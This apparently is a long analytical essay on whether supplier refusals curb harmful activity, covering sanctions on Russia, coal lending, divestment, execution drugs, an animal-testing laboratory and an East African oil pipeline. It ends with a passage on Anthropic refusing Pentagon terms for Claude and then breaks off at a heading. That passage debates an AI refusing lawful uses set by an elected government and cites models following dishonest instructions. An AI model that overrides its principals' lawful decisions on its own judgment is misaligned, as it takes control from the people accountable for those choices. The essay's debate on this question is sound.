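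The mark-up has lasted far longer than the price spike in methamphetamine. Small drug producers could look for another source of ingredients, but few countries can make precision bearings in quantity, and most of them have joined the sanctions. Smugglers and intermediary countries filled some gaps. *Latest developments in Russian imports of sanctioned technology products* (Simola, 2023) found that most Russian imports of sanctioned technology had fallen considerably by the first half of 2023, but some had grown substantially, partly through Central Asia and the Caucasus. The French research centre CEPII (2025) estimated that switching suppliers raised the price of Russian imports by 12%, far less than the mark-up on the Chinese goods. It also noted that Europe had coped with the loss of Russian gas similarly, by paying more for gas from other suppliers.

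Korhonen and Simola concluded that the sanctions had limited Russia's access to critical goods, but they did not stop the war. Another source close to the Russian government told Reuters that without Chinese technology Russia could not have made "a single missile, let alone a drone". If that is roughly right, China's participation in the sanctions would have achieved far more than any price rise has. *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia* (Simola, 2026) concludes that sanctions raised Russia's costs but could not replace financial and material support for Ukraine.

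### Banks that feared American sanctions

A Russian importer also needs a bank to pay the Chinese seller. In December 2023 President Biden signed an order that let the US Treasury impose sanctions on foreign banks that deal with Russia's military industry. Kenyon explains in *Secondary Sanctions* that American law cannot control whom a Chinese bank serves in China, but it can forbid Americans to deal with that bank. FREE Policy Briefs point out that almost every dollar payment in the world passes through an American bank, so a foreign bank that loses access to American banks can hardly do business in dollars.

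No Chinese law required the banks to drop Russian clients, but many did. At least two ordered audits of their Russian business within weeks and planned to stop serving the Russian arms industry in any currency, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Ukrinform's *Chinese banks tighten restrictions on Russia after Biden's sanctions order*. They also extended their checks to non-Russian clients who traded with Russia. In June 2024 the Bank of China's Russian arm, which specialises in yuan payments between Russia and China, suspended dealings with US-sanctioned Russian lenders, according to The Moscow Times' *Bank of China Halts Payments With Sanctioned Russian Lenders* (2024).

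Trade then moved to smaller banks and underground channels. A British expert on financial crime described this to Radio Free Europe's *China In Eurasia Briefing* as a "burner bank strategy". The trade passes through small institutions that do not need dollars and whose failure would not hurt the Chinese economy, so American threats do little to deter them. Bermingham reported in *European Union sanctions 2 Chinese banks over aid to Russia* that the European Union blacklisted two such lenders from Chinese cities near the Russian border in 2025.

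America's threat of sanctions is strongest against the large Chinese banks, but carrying it out would be very costly. Sanctioning one of them could leave American companies unable to pay their Chinese suppliers, according to the Deccan Herald. The large banks have still been cautious, presumably because their Russian business is too small to justify even a slight risk of losing access to dollars.

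Payments were still difficult two and a half years after the order. In June 2026, an executive of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, complained that payment routes had become many times more complex and that intermediary banks often rejected payments without a detailed explanation (South China Morning Post, 2026). A payment that passes through several banks needs all of them to agree, so if one refuses, the importer has to find another route. A price index does not include the burden of this search and delay.

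Russia has also built a workaround. Minority staff of the US Senate Banking Committee (2026) report that A7, a payment network with links to Russian state interests, claims to handle nearly 19% of Russian businesses' foreign trade. That is A7's own figure, and politicians who want tougher sanctions have reason to repeat it, but even a much smaller share would be a substantial state-backed alternative to providers that refuse.

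The banks' refusals overlapped with export controls and rising prices, so the size of their effect on Russia's imports is uncertain. Funke and Wende (2025) simulated trade among three groups of countries, accounting for the loopholes that Russia uses, and found that well-aimed threats against third-country firms impede Russia's imports of critical technology. This result depends on how accurately their model represents evasion.

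### Banks that stopped lending to coal

Banks that stopped financing coal did so under pressure from activists, investors and some regulators, but mostly without a legal order. Most of them stopped after the Paris climate agreement of 2015. Coal is therefore the closest of these cases to voluntary refusal on a large scale. Coal mining and coal power are lawful, and companies and governments defend them as a source of reliable electricity.

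Green and Vallee (2024), in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, identified 82 banks that published coal policies between 2014 and 2021. These banks had previously provided about 60% of the coal industry's debt finance. Some of the policies were much stricter than others. Japan's MUFG refused only to finance new coal-fired power stations and mines that remove mountaintops. Britain's Barclays refused to finance new coal mines and plants. It also planned to drop existing companies, first those that earned more than 50% of their revenue from coal, and to lower that limit to 10% by 2030.

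To compare such policies, Green and Vallee listed many kinds of coal financing and calculated the share that each bank prohibited. On this scale from zero to one, MUFG's policy reaches 0.14 at its strictest and Barclays' reaches 0.93. They then measured each coal company's exposure as

exposure = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + …

where w is the share of its financing that came through a given bank in 2009–2013, and s is the strictness of that bank's policy in the year under study. A company that had relied equally on Barclays and MUFG would eventually have an exposure of about 0.54, while one whose banks had no coal policy would have an exposure of zero.

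The early dates matter because companies chose these banks before anybody had a coal policy. Green and Vallee compared companies in the same country and year, so that a national carbon tax or a fall in local demand for coal would affect both sides of the comparison. In a separate test, they looked at one company's borrowing from several banks in the same year and found that the banks with strict policies supplied less of it. A company that merely wanted to borrow less would have no reason to cut its borrowing from strict banks in particular.

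When exposure rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much companies differ, annual borrowing fell by about 20%. Small companies, mining companies and those that depended heavily on coal were affected most. Green and Vallee found no evidence that companies made up the loss by borrowing from new banks without coal policies or by issuing shares. The finance director of Whitehaven Coal, an Australian miner, called his company's banking relationships "strong" in 2020, but by 2023 he was saying outside funding was increasingly difficult to attract.

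Owners also closed more power stations. After 2015, a plant whose parent company had an exposure one standard deviation higher was 41% more likely to retire in any given year. The same measure did not predict retirements before 2015, which suggests that the exposed companies did not simply own worse plants. For example, if 2% of plants normally retired each year, about 18% would retire over ten years. A 41% increase would raise the annual rate to 2.8% and the ten-year total to about 25%.

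Green and Vallee's working paper estimated that banks' coal exit policies had prevented about one gigaton of carbon emissions, but the published 2025 version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* gives 0.62 gigatons. The working paper's figure was an upper bound, because the power that replaces a closed coal plant usually causes emissions too. World coal production was still growing when Green and Vallee wrote, so the banks' refusals had slowed part of the industry but had not put the whole industry into decline.

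Five banks account for 88% of the weight in the main estimate, so anything unusual about their clients could distort it. Other refusals by lenders have had no such effect. Green and Vallee describe research on Operation Choke Point, a US Justice Department campaign that pressed banks to drop certain businesses. The campaign affected only a small set of banks, and the borrowers replaced the lost loans completely. A study found that banks that had renounced mountaintop mining kept lending to it. Coal was different because the banks responsible for most of the lending had adopted policies and mostly followed them.

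Whether they will continue is uncertain. Between December 2024 and March 2025, the six largest American banks and several Canadian and Japanese ones left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a group with shared climate goals. *Net growth via more coal power* (Oplas, 2025) notes the departures with approval. A bank can leave the alliance and keep its coal policy, but the departures show how quickly support for joint action can weaken. Coordinated pressure on coal has also led to antitrust suits. Green and Vallee's data end in 2021, too early to show what happens if banks return to coal lending.

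### Why selling shares does less

Many universities and pension funds have tried to weaken fossil-fuel companies by selling shares in them. Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) argue in *The Impact of Impact Investing* that this achieves almost nothing. The company received its money when it first issued the shares, and a later sale only changes who owns them. The new owner probably cares less about the harm than the old one did, so the company may even end up with fewer critics among its shareholders.

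Selling can still hurt the company indirectly. If enough investors sell, the share price falls until others are willing to buy. Those buyers earn a higher return on what they paid, and the company must offer that higher return whenever it raises new money. Economists call this required return the *cost of capital*. A project expected to earn 8.5% is worth building if the cost of capital is 8%, but not if it rises to 9%.

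Berk and van Binsbergen calculate the rise from the share of investors who refuse, the share of companies they avoid and how closely the returns of avoided ("dirty") and other ("clean") companies move together. In a simple model with these three inputs, the cost of capital of dirty companies rises by

P × d × g/(1 − g) × (1 − ρ²).

Here P is the extra return investors demand for owning stocks instead of safe assets, d is the dirty companies' fraction of the market, and g is the fraction of wealth whose owners refuse to hold dirty stocks. The term g/(1 − g) measures how much extra stock each remaining investor must hold. The correlation ρ ("rho") equals 1 if clean and dirty stocks always move together. In that case the last term is zero and refusals have no effect, because an investor can swap one kind of stock for the other without taking new risk.

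Socially conscious investors hold under 2% of American stock-market wealth and target about a quarter of companies. If P is 6% and ρ is 0.93, the formula gives a rise in the cost of capital of about 0.4 basis points, or 0.004 of a percentage point. Berk and van Binsbergen estimate 0.44 basis points, which is an extra $4,400 a year for a company that raises $100 million by issuing shares. They argue that refusers would need over 80% of the market to make a significant difference. By the formula, they would need about 83% to raise the cost of capital by a full percentage point.

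Berk and van Binsbergen also checked the prediction against the index of socially responsible companies that the largest social index fund tracks. When the index added or dropped a company, the company's share price and cost of capital barely changed. They advise concerned investors to buy shares and vote, or to fund worthwhile projects that nobody else would.

They go further and claim that refusing to fund a profitable new project is also unlikely to matter, because plenty of other investors will step in. But Green and Vallee looked for replacement lenders in coal and could not find them. The disagreement is about how easily other money can replace the refuser's, and loans differ from shares in several ways that affect this.

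A bank can withhold new loans that a coal company needs to build a mine or repay old debts, but an investor who sells existing shares takes no money from the company. Lenders are also harder to replace than shareholders. Anyone with a brokerage account can buy a listed share at the public price, whereas a new bank has to study the borrower's mines, contracts and debts before it lends hundreds of millions of dollars. The existing bank already knows all this, so switching is expensive. Many banks also lend only in certain regions or to certain industries.

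The refusers' market share also differed. Investors with less than 2% of the market were avoiding dirty shares, while the banks with coal policies had provided 60% of coal's debt. Operation Choke Point suggests that this difference was essential, since borrowers coped easily when only a few banks refused. Coal companies are also unusually vulnerable because mines and power stations cost a great deal to build. A software company that funds its growth from profits could be barely affected if every bank in the country refused to lend to it.

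| Case | Size of the cut | Added cost | Time to recovery | Effect on the harmful activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methamphetamine ingredients, 1995 | Two suppliers, apparently with over half the market | Price tripled; purity fell from 90% to 20% | Four months for price, about eighteen for purity | Hospital admissions halved, then nearly recovered within eighteen months |
| Controlled goods for Russia, 2021–2024 | Most Western suppliers, but not China | Chinese prices up 87%, against 9% for similar goods sent elsewhere | No recovery by 2024 | 13% fewer Chinese ball bearings; the war continued |
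| Bank finance for coal, 2014–2021 | Banks that had provided about 60% of coal debt | Borrowing about 20% lower* | No recovery by 2021 | Plants 41% more likely to retire in a given year* |
| Sales of "dirty" shares | Investors with under 2% of US stock-market wealth | Cost of capital up by an estimated 0.44 basis points | No clear effect to recover from | No material change expected |

*Four supply cuts compared. An asterisk marks the effect of one standard deviation more exposure to banks' coal policies.*

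## Three long campaigns: execution drugs, an animal-testing laboratory and an oil pipeline

Green and Vallee could measure the effect of the banks' exit from coal because some coal companies lost more credit than others. Most campaigns don't allow this comparison because they target a single project or a few governments. Researchers then have to rely on a case history, an account of who did what, in what order and for what stated reasons.

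The order of events can be strong evidence of cause. When a prison system loses one drug and promptly switches to another, the loss is almost certainly the reason. The reasons people give are weaker evidence, but they are more credible when they are awkward for the speaker, as when a pipeline's managers admit that they struggled to raise money. A case history cannot show what would have happened without the refusals. American states might have executed fewer people anyway, and the pipeline might still have run late.

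### Execution drugs in the United States

Twenty-seven American states permit the death penalty, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *DPI's 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). In a Pew poll that August, 66% of Americans supported it for people convicted of murder, as WUFT's *Florida on pace to break annual execution record for second straight year* (2026) reported. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, calls the death penalty "an appropriate punishment for the worst offenders" and says he owes prompt executions to victims' families, according to KIOS's *Executions nearly double in 2025 due to dramatic rise in Florida* (2025). The operators here are state governments, whose prison departments buy the drugs for lethal injections.

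For nearly 30 years Texas executed prisoners with the same three drugs, which The Texas Tribune's *Timeline* (2014) lists as sodium thiopental to anaesthetise the prisoner, pancuronium bromide to relax the muscles and potassium chloride to stop the heart. Thiopental ran short first. Hospira, an American company, had planned to make it in Italy, but Italian authorities wanted a guarantee that nobody would use it in executions. According to The Texas Tribune's *Texas Decides on Substitute Execution Drug* (2011), Texas had five executions scheduled when it followed Oklahoma in switching to pentobarbital, a similar drug that vets often use to put animals down. DW's *Pfizer bans use of lethal injection drugs* (2016) reports that the European Union banned exports of an execution sedative in 2011.

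Other manufacturers in America and abroad then also began to refuse. In May 2016 Pfizer, which had recently acquired several potential execution drugs, restricted their sale. By then all 25 companies with American approval to make such drugs had declared their opposition, according to *Pfizer blocks sales of its drugs for executions* (Dyer, 2016).

These companies gave up almost no revenue. BBC News' *Texas execution* reported that the drugs for one execution cost Texas $86 in 2010. At that price, 50 executions a year would have earned all the manufacturers together about $4,300. But continuing to supply prisons could damage a company's reputation and upset its shareholders. New York State's pension fund, a major investor in Pfizer, had threatened two other drug companies with shareholder resolutions until they imposed controls, according to the Anchorage Daily News (2016). The fund kept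 its shares and used its votes, much as Berk and van Binsbergen recommend.

Contrary to the simple model of blocking, refusals by all 25 manufacturers did not close this stage of the supply chain, partly because manufacturers sell through wholesalers. Pfizer (2016) limited seven products to selected buyers and promised to monitor them, but a prison needs only one reseller who breaks the rules. States could also turn to compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order and were not among the 25. The Death Penalty Information Center (2025) notes that the shortage drove states to other sources, some of them illegal.

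#### What the states paid

Execution drug prices rose from tens of dollars to hundreds of thousands. The Texas prices below come from BBC News, the Ohio price from ABC13's *States*, and the Virginia price from CBS News. The Idaho and Utah figures come from The Indiana Lawyer's *New document shows Indiana paid $900,000 for execution drug*, and the Indiana figures from Indiana Public Media's *New records show additional Indiana dollars paid* (2026).

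| State | Year | Drugs for one execution |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 2010 | $86 |
| Ohio | 2011 | $2,158 |
| Texas | 2012 | $1,287 |
| Virginia | 2016 | $33,000 |
| Idaho | 2023 | about $17,000 |
| Utah | 2024 | about $100,000 |
| Indiana | 2024 | $300,000 |
| Indiana | October 2025 | $100,000 |

*Prices paid for execution drugs. The Idaho figure assumes five grams of pentobarbital per dose.*

Between February 2024 and October 2025, Indiana spent at least $1.275 million on pentobarbital and carried out three executions, a cost of $425,000 per execution. Nearly half the money went on doses that expired unused. By comparison, an average death-penalty trial in Indiana cost about $385,000, according to a 2015 state report.

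Indiana nearly stopped buying execution drugs because of these prices. In June 2025 its governor, Mike Braun, said he would not stock drugs at "$300,000 a pop" and invited a debate about the death penalty, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Governor Says Indiana Will Not Purchase More Lethal Injection Drugs*. Within months the state bought another dose for $100,000 and executed Roy Ward. Nobody outside the deal knows why the price fell by two-thirds, but the seller may have learned how much Indiana would pay.

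Short shelf lives may also, perversely, give officials a reason to hurry executions before scarce drugs expire. The Death Penalty Information Center's *New Documents Reveal Texas Has Spent More Than $775,000* quotes a defence lawyer who described the state's drug purchases as "a constant game of use it or lose it".

#### Secret suppliers

States made it easier for suppliers to sell execution drugs by keeping the suppliers' names secret. WGBH (2017) reported that a 2016 Virginia law forbade the state to reveal anything about its dealings with the compounding pharmacies that sold it the drugs. Indiana's law keeps suppliers' identities out of court cases too, and exempts suppliers from oversight by the pharmacy and medical licensing boards. Florida, which executes more people than any other state, does not disclose where it gets its drugs.

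Secrecy removes most of a supplier's reason to refuse, because protesters, shareholders and drug companies such as Pfizer cannot put pressure on a pharmacy they cannot identify. It also makes it harder for manufacturers to trace how their drugs reach prisons. Indiana's prison department told a court in 2025 that its pentobarbital came from a pharmaceutical manufacturer rather than a compounding pharmacy. If so, either a manufacturer had quietly agreed to sell or a reseller had ignored the manufacturer's wishes, and the secrecy law makes it hard to find out which.

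#### States that stopped, and what they did next

Louisiana went 15 years without an execution, and South Carolina went more than a decade. In *14 people have been executed in eight states so far this year*, Death Penalty Focus attributes both gaps to the states' inability to obtain drugs. Ohio Governor Mike DeWine cited the same problem when he postponed until 2028 all five executions scheduled for 2025 (Newsday, 2025).

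Ohio's explanation is only partly convincing, because neighboring Indiana bought pentobarbital in 2024. Ohio could probably have found some too if it had been willing to pay as much and keep the seller's identity secret. A shortage gives a hesitant governor a practical reason to delay executions without having to oppose the death penalty. Refusals may therefore have worked best on officials who were already reluctant.

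Other states changed the method of execution. Alabama was the first to execute prisoners with nitrogen gas, and Louisiana used it in 2025 to end a long pause in executions. Airgas, a large distributor, had already announced in 2019 that supplying nitrogen for executions conflicted with its values. Air Products and Matheson took similar positions after Alabama's first nitrogen execution, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Three Largest Nitrogen Gas Manufacturers in the U.S. Prohibit Products from Use*.

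Nitrogen is much harder to withhold than pentobarbital. It makes up most of the air, and laboratories, factories and hospitals buy it in cylinders every day. Airgas alone had 24 branches in Alabama, and state agencies other than the prison department spent over $287,000 with it in one year, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Airgas Will Not Supply Nitrogen for Executions*. A government that buys gas for its forensic laboratories can presumably get a cylinder to its prisons. Worth Rises' *Stop Corporations from Enabling Gas Executions* claims that Alabama's executioners did use Airgas nitrogen because the company failed to enforce its ban on supplying executions.

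A court hindered Alabama's use of nitrogen in executions more than the gas companies did. In June 2026 a federal judge ruled that the state's nitrogen procedure was unconstitutionally cruel and barred Alabama from using it on a prisoner named Jeffery Lee. Alabama appealed, but said it would execute him by lethal injection instead.

On 1 July 2026 Idaho made the firing squad, which needs almost nothing from outside suppliers, its main method of execution. The state had spent $200,000 on injection drugs since 2023, and all of them expired unused. The firing squad uses volunteers from law enforcement and a new chamber that cost almost $1 million, about as much as the drugs for ten lethal injections at Utah's price for pentobarbital. Refusals by drug companies can now add at most roughly $1 million to Idaho's costs, because a state can always build its own chamber. Indiana's House narrowly rejected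 a firing squad bill the same year.

#### Who bears the loss of quality

Losing a bank hurts a shop's owner, but when a prison loses its preferred execution drug, some of the harm falls on the prisoner. WUFT reported that Floridians for Alternatives to the Death Penalty, which opposes executions, said prison records from 2025 showed expired drugs and incomplete doses. According to the Death Penalty Information Center, witnesses saw signs of pain and distress at all of Alabama's nitrogen executions.

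So a manufacturer that refuses may prevent some executions and make others more painful. Supporters of refusal can reply that the state chooses the substitute and is responsible for it, and that some of the worst failures were unrelated to drug supply. In Idaho in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026, for example, staff abandoned executions because they could not insert an intravenous line. But a company that cares about consequences still has to consider what the prison is likely to use instead.

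#### Did refusals reduce the number of executions?

Executions in the United States peaked at 98 in 1999 and fell to 25 in 2024. WPXI's *Man set to be put to death for a police officer's killing* (2026) attributes the long decline partly to drug shortages, but also to legal battles and falling public support. Much of the decline happened before the shortages began. Executions fell by about 6% a year from 1999 to 2009, when there were 52, and by about 5% a year from 2009 to 2024. Comparing single years is crude, but these figures don't show the decline speeding up after manufacturers began refusing to supply drugs.

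Executions then rose to 47 in 2025, the most since 2009. Of these, 39 were by lethal injection, five by nitrogen and three by firing squad, according to TAG24's *Florida puts Ronald Heath to death in state's first execution of 2026* (2026). N+'s *Florida Realiza Ejecución 21 y Rompe Récord de Penas de Muerte* (2026) reported 40 executions in 2026 as of 1 December.

Florida carried out 19 executions in 2025 and 21 of the country's 40 in 2026, while executions in the rest of the country fell from 28 to 19. In Axios' *America is seeing an uptick in executions* (2026), the director of the Death Penalty Information Center attributes the 2025 rise to the Trump administration's enthusiasm and to state officials who went along with it. Refusals probably caused long pauses in several states, but they did not stop a governor who wanted executions and had a secret supplier.

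### Huntingdon Life Sciences

Huntingdon Life Sciences, a British company, tested drugs and other chemicals, partly on animals, for some of the world's biggest pharmaceutical firms. Its defenders argued that new medicines need such tests before people take them. The trade secretary, Patricia Hewitt, told Parliament that its work was "a legitimate and strictly regulated business" (Hansard, 2001).

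Animal rights activists tried to close the animal-testing laboratory by driving away its suppliers. Some committed crimes, including intimidation and assault, against its staff, suppliers and customers. The banks and insurers that left were therefore often protecting their employees, whatever they thought of animal testing. Their departures show what happens to an operator when nobody in the market will serve it, but not how many firms would refuse after peaceful persuasion.

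The company nearly failed in January 2001. Its £22.6 million debt facility with the Royal Bank of Scotland was about to expire when an anonymous American backer stepped in, according to The Pharma Letter's *Huntingdon rescued by US backer*. The British government had intervened, and the Royal Bank agreed to write off £11 million of debt, the Progress Educational Trust reported. The financial regulator also took the unusual step of letting the new backers stay anonymous, which made it safer for them to help the company, as secrecy did for suppliers of execution drugs.

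Besides new loans, Huntingdon needed a bank to receive its customers' payments and pay its staff. NatWest, part of the Royal Bank, stopped doing this later that year, and no other commercial bank in Britain would take over. In July 2001 the Department of Trade and Industry set aside one of its own accounts for Huntingdon at the Bank of England, which normally serves only government departments and commercial banks. More than £100 million in receipts and payments could pass through the account each year, according to The Independent's *Bank of England agrees to bail out animal testing company*.

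This service cost taxpayers very little. Hewitt told Parliament that Huntingdon would get no overdraft or other financial support and that her department would recover the direct costs from the company. The government only had to move money that Huntingdon already had. Losing its account had threatened the whole firm, but the state could remove that threat with an ordinary administrative arrangement.

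An activist told The Independent that his group had targeted the Royal Bank because of its loan, and had never campaigned against a bank simply for providing banking facilities. The state's account came without a loan, so it did not give the group that reason to campaign. The Bank of England would have been a difficult target in any case, because it has no high-street customers to lose.

Hewitt insisted that the government did not intend to become a "supplier of last resort" for companies in temporary difficulty. Seventeen months later it was providing Huntingdon with insurance as well, because the company's broker, Marsh, had left after activists demonstrated outside Marsh's offices. According to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Huntingdon bail-out*, this was the first time the British government had insured a commercial company, apart from terrorism cover. British law requires employers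 to insure against injuries to their staff, so the laboratory could not have operated lawfully without cover.

The help was controversial even among the company's defenders. Guldberg (2001), in *Animal research*, welcomed the bank account but thought ministers had no right to pose as rescuers, because the governing Labour Party had given up its small shareholding in Huntingdon. She thought the government's defensiveness had encouraged the campaign, which is the kind of spiral Glover described.

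Huntingdon survived. It moved its corporate base to the United States, merged with another research company in 2015 to form Envigo, and passed most of its laboratory business to the American firm LabCorp in 2019. British courts meanwhile jailed several leading activists for conspiring to blackmail companies that dealt with Huntingdon. The years of pressure were still expensive, because Huntingdon lost suppliers and also orders from drug companies, and having a state bank account could not win those orders back.

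Ministers justified their help by pointing to the crimes. In Hansard (2002), Hewitt promised to protect companies from "intimidation and harassment" by extremists. Ministers might have done less if the banks had left only because they disapproved of animal testing. But Huntingdon's managing director saw the bank account as support for "our whole industry", and a government that values a large pharmaceutical sector has a reason to keep its testing laboratories open even if suppliers leave by choice rather than under threat.

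### The East African Crude Oil Pipeline

Uganda discovered oil in 2006 but has no coast, so the East African Crude Oil Pipeline is meant to carry its crude about 1,440 kilometres to the Tanzanian port of Tanga. TotalEnergies of France owns 62% of the pipeline company, the state oil companies of Uganda and Tanzania own 15% each, and China's state-controlled CNOOC owns 8%. The Ugandan and Tanzanian governments defend the pipeline as a source of export income and jobs. The Rio Times' *Uganda Oil Pipeline Is 92% Complete* (2026) reports a Tanzanian official's figure of about 10,000 construction jobs, three-quarters of them for Tanzanians. Opponents object to the extra carbon emissions, the environmental damage along the route and the treatment of the people who live there.

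Opponents asked banks and insurers not to finance or insure the pipeline, and many large ones agreed. Banks that publicly ruled out financing it include BNP Paribas, Société Générale, Barclays, Deutsche Bank and Standard Chartered, and insurers that ruled out covering it include Allianz, AXA, Munich Re and Swiss Re. Construction has continued, so the company presumably found insurance elsewhere. Businessfront (2025) reports that the German fund manager Union Investment withdrew its support for TotalEnergies in the region, partly over human rights.

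After the final investment decision in February 2022, the owners first paid for construction with their own money, according to TanzaniaInvest's *EACOP Secures First Financing Tranche for East African Crude Oil Pipeline Project*. The first outside loans came in March 2025 from the African Export-Import Bank, Standard Bank of South Africa, Stanbic Bank Uganda, KCB Bank Uganda and the Islamic Corporation for the Development of the Private Sector. PE Media Network understood these loans to be worth $1 billion, about a fifth of the estimated $5 billion cost.

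Coal companies in Green and Vallee's study could not replace the banks that left them, but the pipeline's owners could, partly because they were rich. A small mining company cannot pay for a new mine itself, whereas TotalEnergies and three state-controlled companies could keep building for three years without outside loans. The new lenders also had little reason to follow European banks' climate policies, since several of them exist to finance African development.

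#### How much did refusals add to the cost?

The 2020 plan was to spend about $3.5 billion on the pipeline. By April 2026 the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis put the cost at $5.6 billion, according to Africa News Agency's *Energy* (2026). The extra $2 billion cannot all be attributed to refusals, because steel, shipping and borrowing became more expensive worldwide after 2020, and large pipelines often exceed their budgets even when every bank is willing to lend.

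The refusals themselves might have cost the owners roughly $130 million a year, though this estimate uses assumed rates because the true ones are confidential. If the African lenders charged three percentage points more than European banks would have, the extra interest on $1 billion would be $30 million a year. If the owners also had to put in $2 billion that they had hoped to borrow, and could have earned five points more on it elsewhere than a loan would have cost, they lost another $100 million a year. The total is a serious expense, but a company the size of TotalEnergies can bear it, and much of it would not appear in a construction budget.

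Delay may have cost more. An executive of Uganda's state oil company told S&P Global that the launch had slipped from 2024 to 2025 and then 2026 amid environmental opposition and "financing challenges". The chairman of Tanzania's state oil company also acknowledged financing trouble in bne IntelliNews' *Tanzania's $5bn EACOP oil pipeline 70% complete*. Both men work for owners of the pipeline and had little reason to exaggerate its opponents' influence, although lack of money can also be an excuse for poor management.

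The pace of construction supports them. The pipeline was 58% complete in early May 2025, just over three years after the investment decision, an average of about 1.5 percentage points a month. By the end of December, with the first loans in place, it had reached 79%, according to Zawya's *Uganda, Tanzania set October start for first oil exports via pipeline* (2026), an average of about 2.6 points a month since May. One would expect this increase if a shortage of money had been holding the builders back. But projects also tend to speed up once surveys, land purchases and pipe deliveries are done, so the loans may not explain all of it.

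Progress then slowed again without any new shortage of finance. The pipeline was 93.9% complete on 18 November 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Uganda and Tanzania Fast-Track Oil Pipeline* (2026), so it had advanced by only about 1.4 percentage points a month since the end of 2025. It had missed its 31 July 2026 target for first oil. Uganda's oil regulator blamed the missed target largely on delays to specialised equipment caused by the war in the Middle East.

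The delay falls roughly into two parts. At the time of the investment decision, the partners hoped to start production in the last quarter of 2025, according to NTV Uganda's *Panorama*. The target then slipped by about seven months to July 2026, which NTV Uganda linked to financing trouble. It later slipped another eleven months to June 2027, and this second delay seems to have mostly other causes. The two may be connected, however, because a pipeline that had opened on time in 2025 would not have been waiting for equipment when the war disrupted deliveries.

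At full flow of 216,000 barrels a day and an assumed price of $60 a barrel, the pipeline would carry about $13 million of oil a day, so a seven-month delay postpones about $2.7 billion in revenue. The owners can still earn that money later because the oil remains in the ground. For the same reason, a short delay prevents few emissions unless world demand for oil falls in the meantime and some of the crude becomes unprofitable to extract.

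No oil is flowing yet. Officials expect crude to reach a pumping station in Uganda in December 2026 and the Tanzanian coast in February 2027, with the first commercial oil by the end of June. The presidents of Uganda and Tanzania met in November and ordered their officials to speed up the work.

### What decided the outcomes

| | Execution drugs | Huntingdon Life Sciences | East African pipeline |
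|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | All 25 approved makers refused; pharmacies and resellers remained | No commercial bank in Britain would provide an account | Many Western banks refused; five African and Islamic lenders agreed |
| Operator's determination | High in Florida, lower in Ohio | High, since the firm's survival was at stake | High, with billions of dollars already spent |
| State backstop | Secrecy laws and other execution methods | Government bank account and insurance | State-owned shareholders and political support |
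| Outcome | Pauses of up to 15 years in some states, while others continued | Survived, but lost orders | Higher costs and a delay; no oil by late November 2026 |

*The three campaigns compared.*

The effect of a refusal depended more on whether and how quickly a government stepped in than on how many suppliers were willing to help. Huntingdon had the fewest willing suppliers, since its search for a British bank had failed completely, yet it was back in business as soon as the government gave it an account. The pipeline had thousands of possible lenders but took three years to get its first loan.

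That intervention took a different form each time. American states mostly left private firms to supply the drugs and protected them with secrecy. Britain provided the missing services itself. In East Africa the governments were part-owners from the beginning, so they had put public money into the project before most banks were asked for any. None of this was very expensive for a government. Even Indiana's drug bill, which shocked its governor, came to less than 20 cents for each of the state's nearly seven million residents.

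A government that runs the project can also change suppliers, as the Pentagon did when it replaced the AI model Claude. But it can give up for political reasons that have little to do with price. Ohio and Indiana faced the same reluctant drug industry, and only one of them went on with executions. A campaign against a state project may therefore gain more from making the project awkward for undecided officials than from raising its cost.

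All three cases also come from a biased sample. A campaign becomes long and famous only if its target holds out, and a project that collapses when the first bank refuses gets little press coverage. Famous cases therefore tend to involve unusually determined operators and generous governments, and to make refusal look less effective than it is against ordinary businesses.

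## AI and cloud companies that refused governments

Unlike a spam pharmacy, a government can compel a reluctant supplier to sell or punish it for refusing. Some technology companies have refused governments anyway. In the best-documented case, Anthropic rejected terms that the US Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, demanded for Anthropic's Claude AI models. The department then tried to cut Anthropic off from many of its other customers.

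### The "many hands" argument

One argument for such refusals comes from Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, a long description of the values and behaviour that the company wants its models to have, which it also uses to train them. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who seized power illegitimately in the past needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and ordinary employees.
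2. Those people could refuse, and if enough of them did, the attempt failed.
3. AI systems may become able to do much of their work, so a leader could manage without them.
4. Unless the AI systems also refuse, an old check on power disappears.

Anthropic therefore wants Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, including Anthropic itself.

History offers some support for the first two steps. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. But soldiers and officials have obeyed plenty of usurpers, so this check was never reliable. The third step is a forecast. No army can yet replace its soldiers with software, though reading intercepted messages or compiling lists of suspects may already take fewer people. Machines may also be less likely than people to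 refuse, since language models carried out dishonest instructions more often than humans did in experiments by Köbis and colleagues.

Even if Claude always refused, a leader could turn to another developer or download an open-weight model. If four developers sold equally good models and each independently refused with 80% probability, all four would refuse only 41% of the time.

A model must also recognise an illegitimate request. Anthropic asks Claude to consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process or by fraud and force, whether courts and the press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. A model that sees one document at a time often cannot judge these things.

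### The case for leaving it to elected governments

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the main objection in February 2026, when he wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president who misuses the army, but not Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Congress and the courts already limit what the army may do, and a supplier that adds its own limits is substituting its judgement for theirs. If the makers of engines, maps and radios all did the same, an elected government might struggle to defend the country.

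Thayer (2026) made a narrower version of this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over how the military lawfully uses its product, arguing that this leaves the military uncertain about its own operations.

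Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Part of his reply to the Pentagon was that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a use may be lawful only because Congress has never considered it.

The "many hands" argument applies mainly to the surveillance part of this dispute, because a government that watches all its own citizens can use what it learns to stay in power. It applies less to autonomous weapons aimed at a foreign army, although a government could turn the same weapons on its own people. Anthropic's stated objection to autonomous weapons was mostly that Claude was not yet reliable enough.

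### How Anthropic lost the Pentagon

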